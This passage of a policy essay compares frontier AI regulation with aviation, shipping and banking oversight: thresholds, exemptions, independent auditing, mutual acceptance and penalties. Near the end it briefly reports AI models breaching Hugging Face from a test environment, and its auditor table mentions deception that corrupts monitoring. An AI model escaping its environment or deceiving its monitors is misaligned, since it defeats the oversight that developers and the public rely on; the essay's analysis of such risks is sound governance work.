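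In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) also criticises Amodei, but agrees that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous and thinks regulation can change companies' incentives. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one, and questions whether the industry should police itself. Karpf's objection supports having someone other than Anthropic write the rules, while Sacks's supports applying them to fewer companies.

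Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to examine its proposals closely, but it does not show that they are bad. The better test is whether the required work reduces a real danger and falls on the companies that create it.

### Four ways to lighten the burden

Governments can reduce the burden on small companies in several ways. The table applies some of them to the two companies in the €20 million example, assuming that the regulator detects any missing tests:

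| Arrangement | Larger company pays | Smaller company pays | Who can save by testing less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company pays for its own tests | €20 million (2% of revenue) | €20 million (40%) | Neither |
| Companies below €500 million in revenue are exempt | €20 million (2%) | Nothing | The smaller company |
| Small companies have simpler paperwork, worth €5 million | €20 million (2%) | €15 million (30%) | Neither, if the tests stay the same |
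| Both pay the same share of revenue into a testing fund | €38.1 million (3.8%) | €1.9 million (3.8%) | Neither |
| The government pays for all the tests | Nothing | Nothing | Neither |

An exemption helps the smaller company most, but it is the only arrangement here that lets a company gain by doing less safety assurance. The others reduce the cost but still require companies to test.

### What happens just below a threshold

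A threshold also affects companies close to it. Suppose an American developer with revenue just under $500 million keeps 30% as profit, or $150 million. If crossing the threshold added $20 million in costs, the developer would need revenue of about $567 million to earn the same profit. It might put off growing or license its technology to a larger company. If crossing cost only $562,000, revenue of about $502 million would be enough, and few companies would change their plans to avoid it.

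SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliated companies toward its revenue threshold, so a large group cannot avoid the threshold by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. The increase in duties at that threshold is also smaller because, according to a California Legislature analysis, developers above the computing threshold must report critical incidents whatever their revenue.

However, a company's revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. Safe Superintelligence, an American AI company, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. A company like that could train a frontier model and still fall below a revenue threshold.

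A threshold based on computing power is closer to the source of the risk, because it depends on the model and not on the size of the company. But a developer planning to use 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations could get below California's threshold of 10²⁶ by using about a tenth less, perhaps with little loss of performance. Outsiders would struggle to show that it had done this to escape the law, since developers also have ordinary reasons to save computing power.

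Developers might also try to leave some computing power out of the total. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that unclear counting rules could create loopholes. California's law closes one such loophole by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as JD Supra's *California SB 53* explains. A developer also keeps its duties for a model that has crossed the threshold, even if it later uses less computing power. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains that a company in the EU may have to notify the authorities before it finishes training, because it can estimate the total when it plans the work.

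Raising a threshold would spare more small companies but leave more of the dangerous models outside the rules. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and modify until few safeguards remain.

### Small aircraft and Part 23

Aviation authorities relax requirements mainly according to the aircraft, not the size of its manufacturer. A small company that builds an airliner must meet the airliner standards. Small aeroplanes have separate American standards, called Part 23. The FAA's rewrite of Part 23 took effect on 30 August 2017.

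The old standards grouped aircraft by weight and engine type, and often prescribed particular design features. The FAA's *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016) replaced many of those design requirements with the results a design must achieve. The new standards cover aeroplanes with up to 19 passenger seats and a maximum take-off weight of up to 19,000 pounds. They group these aeroplanes by passenger numbers and speed, so an aircraft for two people does not have to meet every requirement that applies to one for 19.

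Congress had ordered the reform in the Small Airplane Revitalization Act of 2013. The government expected it to lower costs and bring new safety equipment to market sooner, without making aircraft less safe, according to an FAA announcement republished by HeliHub (2017). Manufacturers made much the same case in AviationPros' *GAMA Praises Part 23 Final Rule* (2016). Their trade association had co-chaired the committee whose recommendations the FAA largely followed.

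Manufacturers can now rely on detailed methods that industry standards committees write and the FAA accepts. This could save small companies from inventing their own, but larger companies can send more engineers to the committees and may have more influence over the methods. Griffin and Takahashi (2023), in *A Break from Tradition*, also discuss possible legal weaknesses in the new approach.

Evidence of the reform's results is scarce. The promised savings were forecasts, and measuring the actual savings would require comparing the cost and duration of similar projects before and after 2017. Accident rates for the whole fleet would not show how the reform affected safety, because most small aircraft in service have older designs. Flying's *FAA Revises Part 23* noted that the reform offered owners of these older aircraft little relief.

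The limits may also influence what manufacturers build. Textron's Cessna SkyCourier, a new design, is at both limits, with up to 19 passengers and a maximum take-off weight of 19,000 pounds. This does not prove that Textron was trying to avoid the airliner standards, since American airlines must also carry a flight attendant on aircraft with more than 19 passenger seats.

Part 23 reduced requirements for large and small manufacturers alike, so it gave manufacturers no reason to stay small. An equivalent approach for AI would base the amount of testing on what a model can do and how people will use it. This would be harder for AI because an authority can count an aircraft's seats before it flies, but may need the expensive tests to find out what a model can do.

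### Simpler paperwork and public testing

The European Commission has chosen to offer relief based on company size. In November 2025 it proposed extending simpler AI Act procedures, including for technical documentation, to "small mid-caps". Wired-Gov's *EU simplification agenda* gives the limits as 750 staff and €150 million in annual turnover. Eunews (2025) reported that the Commission estimated its relief for smaller companies would save them at least €225 million a year in total. This does not show how much any one company would save.

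A rule can let small companies file simpler documents and still be neutral if they must run the same tests and meet the same standard as large ones. If the shorter form leaves out evidence the authority needs, small companies gain an advantage by doing less safety assurance. A frontier developer could be small enough to qualify, since a company with a few hundred staff can train a powerful model.

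Public funding can lower companies' compliance costs without reducing the evidence required, as it already does for the FAA's part of aircraft certification. SB 53 creates a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research and safety testing. According to a California Legislature analysis, the cost of running the cluster is unknown but potentially significant, and private donations could cover some of it.

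A public cluster would help most with tests that need a lot of computing power. It would not supply the specialists who design the tests or compensate a company for sales lost while the tests run. Funding would also not be enough without a requirement, because a company that cut assurance could still gain by reaching the market first, as in the earlier two-developer example.

The testing fund in the table would spare taxpayers the cost of profitable companies' tests. But the larger company would pay €18.1 million towards its competitor's tests, and might reasonably object if that competitor had wealthy investors. The fund would also need to limit how many models each company could submit, or a small developer could leave its rivals to pay for a large number of tests.

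## Which institutional features keep the assurance burden neutral?

A testing fund or a revenue exemption changes who pays for assurance. How authorities write, check and enforce the requirement determines whether a company can still gain by doing less assurance than its rivals. Aviation relies on seven features to prevent this. Shipping and banking also have common standards, and they show how well some of these features work when governments differ in strictness.

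### A market access condition

When a company must show its safety evidence before it can sell, cutting assurance loses customers. This is why COMAC has spent years on the European review of its C919.

Shipping uses the same condition against lenient governments. Every merchant ship has a flag state, the country where its owner registers it, and that country must check that the ship meets international safety standards. Owners can choose their flag, so a country can attract ships by checking very little. As a second check, the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU) has authorities in 27 countries, nearly all European, inspect foreign ships that call at their ports. They can detain a dangerous ship until its owner repairs it.

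Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 16,474 inspections in 2025. Inspectors found faults in about 60% of them and detained the ship in 688 cases, or 4.18%. They also banned ships from the region's ports 19 times. The Paris MoU ranks flags on white, grey and black lists according to three years of results:

| Flag | List | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
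| Norway | White | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% |
| Panama | White | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% |
| Saint Vincent and the Grenadines | Grey | 245 | 19 | 7.8% |
| Comoros | Black | 254 | 59 | 23.2% |
| Cameroon | Black | 138 | 44 | 31.9% |

Inspectors select ships partly by risk, and they count a flag's record when assessing that risk. An owner who picks a lenient flag can therefore expect more inspections, which takes away some of the benefit.

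These numbers show that port inspectors catch many ships that their flag states had let through, but they are weaker evidence that shipping has become safer. According to *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*, the equivalent body in Asia and the Pacific sees a strong correlation between its detention rate and a falling casualty rate. But that body is judging its own work, and casualties could also have fallen for other reasons, such as better ships.

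Port inspections miss ships that never enter port. The Paris MoU warns that substandard ships pass through its members' coastal waters without stopping, and that some sail under false flags with fraudulent certificates. AI models with downloadable weights can likewise reach users without passing any point where an authority could stop them.

Frontier AI has part of this feature for models that companies sell as a service. The EU can take a model off the market but does not approve it before release. China reviews many public chatbots before launch, though mostly for other hazards. The United States has no such condition.

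### The same scope for the same hazards

A common scope requires rival companies to study the same hazards, so none can save money by leaving one out. Boeing and Airbus come close to this when they certify all-new airliners for both North America and Europe. A common scope fails when a company can influence how the authority classifies its product, as Boeing did when it presented MCAS as part of an older system.

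Brundage and colleagues compared which risks the main AI rules covered as of January 2026:

| Risk | Companies' own policies | California and New York laws | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | Partly | Partly | Fully |
| Unintended behaviour by the AI system | Partly | Partly | Fully |
| Theft of models or data, and tampering | Fully | Fully | Fully |
| Social harms, such as emotional dependence on AI | Partly | Not covered | Partly |

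The companies that signed the Code's safety chapter therefore have to examine nearly the same hazards, while a developer that follows only American state law has to examine fewer.

Agreeing on how thorough safety assurance should be is harder, because each developer largely judges its own risks. Large banks have a similar freedom. All banks must hold capital, meaning owners' money that can absorb losses, but large banks may use their own models to estimate how much they need. A bank with an optimistic model can hold less capital and offer lower prices.

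The Basel Committee, where central banks and regulators agree on common standards for banks, tried to limit the advantage a bank gains from using optimistic risk models. Its "output floor" prevents a bank's measured risk from falling below 72.5% of what a standard formula gives. An AI regulator could do something similar by setting common tests whose results a company's own assessment could not override.

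But the floor works only where governments adopt it. Wilkes (2026) reported in *Europe's next chore* that the United States had rejected it, which left the EU with difficult decisions about its own version.

### A checker independent of the developer

An independent checker has no reason to help a product reach the market on time. Relying on a manufacturer's own employees to do the checking is dangerous. In the case of the 737 MAX, some of those employees knew that a pilot had reacted slowly, but the FAA never heard about it.

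Shipping also relies on private checkers, because flag states often delegate surveys to "recognised organisations" that shipowners pay. When port inspectors detain a ship over a fault that such an organisation should have caught, the Paris MoU counts this against the organisation in its published performance ratings. Its latest report rated 11 organisations high, 18 medium and 3 low. Faults for which these organisations were responsible had become more common. The ratings give the organisations a reason to protect their reputation for strictness, although they do not make them independent.

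For AI, Brundage and colleagues describe what an outside auditor would do at each of their four assurance levels:

| Level | Time needed | What the auditor can examine | What could still escape notice | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model, with safety filters on or off, and some internal documents | Differences between documents and practice; undisclosed models | $300,000–$600,000 |
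| 2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's inner workings, samples of training records, and staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years, with continuous monitoring | All models, decisions and relevant internal communications | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Completely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

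The cost estimates are very uncertain, but they are small for a leading developer. Even $600,000 is 0.12% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. Delay is a bigger problem, because if a release had to wait months for a level 2 audit, a company that accepted the audit could lose its lead if its competitors did not accept one too.

An audit requirement can also fail when companies choose their auditors, because one developer may pass by finding a more lenient firm than its competitor did. Brundage and colleagues therefore want lead auditors to hold no shares in the company they examine, and want the industry to find ways of paying auditors that don't make them depend on their clients. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the American board that oversees the accountants of public companies.

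Frontier AI has only the beginnings of this feature. The EU Code normally requires outside evaluators, but developers choose them. External auditing under the White House accord is voluntary. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits to reach even the lowest level.

### Mutual acceptance with a right to look again

When a regulator accepts another authority's work, exporters do not have to repeat tests. Keeping the right to review that work discourages companies from relying on a lenient regulator at home. EASA and the FAA do both when they validate each other's approvals.

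The protection a second authority provides depends on what it examines. A port inspector normally accepts a ship's certificates but can go on board, test the fire doors and order a fuller inspection if something looks wrong. The authorities that validated the 737 MAX relied more on the FAA's findings and missed the flaw the FAA had missed.

AI has no system of mutual acceptance, because no Western authority issues an approval that another could accept. There is some joint testing, though. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, lists a report on a test that the American and British AI institutes ran together in 2024, before OpenAI released o1, the model they tested.

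A second review by a foreign authority could be easier for AI than for aircraft, because the authority could run its own tests on a model remotely instead of waiting for a manufacturer to lend it an aircraft and crew. It would still need access to a version without safety filters and enough experts to design good tests.

### Audits of the authorities

Governments are more willing to rely on one another's decisions if someone checks that each authority does its job. In aviation, ICAO audits national authorities, and the FAA can restrict a country's airlines if that country's authority falls short.

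The Basel Committee reviews whether its members' banking rules match the agreed standards. It grades 14 parts of each member's rules and then gives an overall grade. Its 2014 *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union* graded the EU "materially non-compliant". Every other member reviewed by then had passed, according to Bruegel's *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III*.

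The committee could not fine the EU or keep its banks out of other markets. Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel 3* (2026) quotes an unnamed public representative as saying the latest review confirmed EU compliance. The public criticism may have helped, but the EU also had its own reasons to strengthen its banks.

According to the Basel Committee's handbook, these reviews compare a member's regulations with the minimum standards, so a government with strict rules and lenient supervisors could still do well. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets anti-money-laundering standards, also assesses whether governments enforce their rules effectively. It measures countries against 11 outcomes and puts those with weak controls on a grey or black list.

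No international body audits AI regulators in this way. Such audits would be difficult to start because the European, Chinese and American state authorities have such different duties that there is no common standard to audit them against.

### Limits on exemptions

Exemptions keep a rule from imposing pointless work, but they also allow companies to do less than their rivals. In aviation, they let derivative aircraft build on a proven design. They also let Boeing keep an old crew-alerting system that a new competitor could not have used.

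Europe's rules on banks' market risk are a warning about exemptions that depend on foreign competitors. Market risk is the danger that the shares, bonds and other assets a bank trades will fall in value. The 2008 financial crisis showed that banks held too little capital against it. The Basel Committee finished stricter standards in 2019, and its members eventually agreed to apply them by January 2023. But the standards don't bind a bank until its own government enacts them.

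EU law set January 2025 as the starting date for the rules, but let the European Commission postpone them for up to two years, or soften them for up to three, if other countries departed from the standards. The Commission postponed them to 2026 and then to 2027, mainly because the United States had not acted, and this used up its power to delay.

In June 2026 the European Commission softened the rules instead. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) starts the new calculation in January 2027, but lets a bank whose requirement would rise apply a multiplier that offsets the increase until the end of 2029. The banks facing the largest increases therefore get the most relief. The Commission also suspended the consequences of failing a test of banks' own risk models. Normally, a trading desk that fails must use the standard formula.

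The European Parliament and the Council had up to six months to object. Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026) treated the measure as another delay, which is roughly what it is in practice.

The Commission has a reasonable case. Banks can easily sell trading services across borders, so a European bank with a higher requirement could lose business to an American one. The Commission also points out in *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* that the EU has applied all the other Basel III standards since January 2025. But the power to adjust the rules works much like the competitor clauses in AI companies' safety frameworks, because it lets the EU require less when others do. It makes requirements for European and American banks more equal, but at a lower level of protection than both sides had agreed to.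 Banks in Canada and Japan, which adopted the standards earlier, may now be at a disadvantage.

Temporary relief can also last. *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* (Wilkes, 2026) reported in May that the Commission would start work later in the year on lasting changes to the market-risk standards, known in the industry as FRTB, again to keep pace with the United States. The final reforms were still unsettled in December, according to *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* (Wilkes, 2026).

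The AI rules limit some exemptions better than others. Europe gives old models until August 2027 to comply, but the Code's security exemption for models weaker than a freely downloadable one has no end date.

The EU AI Act also excludes systems sold exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found similar exclusions in other countries and notes that the rules for these systems are often unpublished. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a developer does less assurance on its military models than on its civilian ones.

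### Penalties larger than the gain from cutting

In the two-developer example, the expected penalty had to exceed the gain from cutting assurance. Detaining a ship meets this test fairly well because the penalty grows with the value of the ship's time and with how long the owner takes to make repairs.

Fixed fines don't scale this way. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is less than an hour's sales for a developer that takes in $10 billion a year. The EU's maximum of 3% of annual turnover equals about 11 days of sales, so releasing a model a few months early could easily be worth more. Frontier AI developers therefore face a strong penalty only where an authority can and would withdraw a model from a large market.

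Legal liability could add to these penalties. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) discusses a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Many other tugs had none either, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo at risk. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not excuse a missing safeguard by showing that its rivals lacked it too, so liability would help counteract competitor clauses.

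Liability also has limits. Victims must prove what caused the harm, and a catastrophe could cost more than the developer owns. American law caps the nuclear industry's liability for an accident, but Kierans and colleagues note that the cap does not limit the actual damage. The EU abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) combines several of these features in one proposal. Governments would create an International AI Organization to certify countries, much as ICAO audits aviation authorities. A country could fail certification because its rules were too lax or because it did not enforce them, according to GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*.

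In one version, a certified country would license three groups:

- developers of models that use more than a set amount of computing, for example 10²⁴ operations
- companies that do large amounts of AI training
- data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips

A threshold of 10²⁴ operations would have required a licence for DeepSeek's V3, which falls below the EU's threshold. National regulators would inspect their own countries' companies, which would help keep technical secrets within each country. The international organisation could carry out inspections for countries that lack the experts to do so.

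Certified countries would then refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export advanced chips to them. To stay certified, a country might have to enforce these restrictions itself. Governments often hesitate to punish a country that violates an international agreement because each hopes another will do it, but Trager and colleagues argue that enforcement here would happen by default.

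The import rule partly addresses the problem of free models, whose developers lose nothing from a sales ban. If China were uncertified, Chinese exporters of cars or phones designed with Chinese AI could lose foreign customers, which would give their government a reason to regulate developers such as Alibaba. It would be difficult to prove which model a manufacturer had used, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods.

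Power politics is a bigger obstacle. The major powers have largely shared an interest in safe aviation, but in AI they are rivals and may suspect inspectors of spying. Trager and colleagues add that if one important country left, others could follow. The United States has no binding federal safety rules for frontier models, so a strict organisation might have to refuse to certify it today. Certified countries would then have to turn away products built with American models, which include the best available.

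The proposal remains part of the debate about AI treaties, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* cites it. Trager and Harack also co-wrote the 2026 auditing paper, which suggests that verifying an agreement between the United States and China might require its highest assurance level. They and their co-authors thought that level might become feasible by late 2027 if large investments began soon. Until then, a certified country would have to take some of its rivals' compliance on trust.

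### Where an AI model differs from an aircraft

An airline registers each of its aircraft, so an authority knows where they are and can ground them all. A developer that runs its model as a service can withdraw or correct it even faster, because every customer uses copies on servers that the developer or its partners control. Once the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them, neither the developer nor an authority can recall them.

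AI products also change much more often than aircraft. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer can make the same model riskier by relaxing a filter or giving it a new tool. A certificate for last month's version may then be misleading. They suggest that each certificate list the conditions it depends on and lapse when one of them changes. To keep the burden neutral, an authority would have to set one definition of an important change for all developers. Otherwise, companies would have the same reason as aircraft manufacturers to describe a big change as a small one.

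The timing of requirements also matters. A prototype aircraft mainly endangers its crew and people below. Kierans and colleagues argue that AI risks emerge during development, because a model could escape control or be stolen before it goes on sale. This concern is more than theoretical, since OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face in an incident that began in a test environment.

Finally, aviation has agreed safety targets and long accident records. Levy and Perl (2026) note in *Bounding the Black Box* that a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours, while no major AI law sets a numerical limit on failure. They propose that an authority set the acceptable probability of failure and the conditions in which the system will operate. A statistical test would then estimate an upper limit on how often the system fails.

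Even in aviation, engineers cannot prove by testing alone that a system meets its safety target. If a system runs for *n* hours without failing, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n* per hour. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion per hour would therefore take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years on a single aircraft. Engineers instead rely on the known failure rates of parts, backup systems, and strict rules for developing software.

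Levy and Perl say that no commercial crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under DO-178. That is true only if "failure" means the software did not do what its designers specified. MCAS did what Boeing designed it to do, but the design was dangerous.

The same formula looks more promising for a chatbot, but only for random errors. Three million test questions without a serious error would support a claimed failure rate below one in a million, if the questions resembled those of real users. Levy and Perl's method excludes deliberate attacks, and someone who wants help with a weapon will search for the rare prompt that works. The method therefore suits their example, an automatic braking system, better than the main dangers of frontier AI.

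Accident records are not yet a substitute. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm, but without knowing how many times people used each system, nobody can turn the reports into a rate comparable to accidents per flight.

These differences affect the seven features unequally:

| Feature | Does it still work for AI? | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Market access condition | For paid services, but poorly for downloadable models | Checks before a developer publishes the weights, and duties for companies that host or use them |
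| Same scope for the same hazards | Yes | The scope must include training and internal use |
| Independent checker | Yes, and AI needs it more because it has no long accident record | Auditors need continuing access to the company, not just to a finished model |
| Mutual acceptance with a right to look again | Only after authorities agree on tests | Acceptance must lapse when the product changes significantly |
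| Audits of the authorities | Yes, once authorities have comparable duties | Auditors should check enforcement as well as written rules |
| Limits on exemptions | Yes | Exemptions should end within months, because models improve so quickly |
| Penalties larger than the gain | Yes, if the company has enough to lose | Penalties must also cover violations before a sale |
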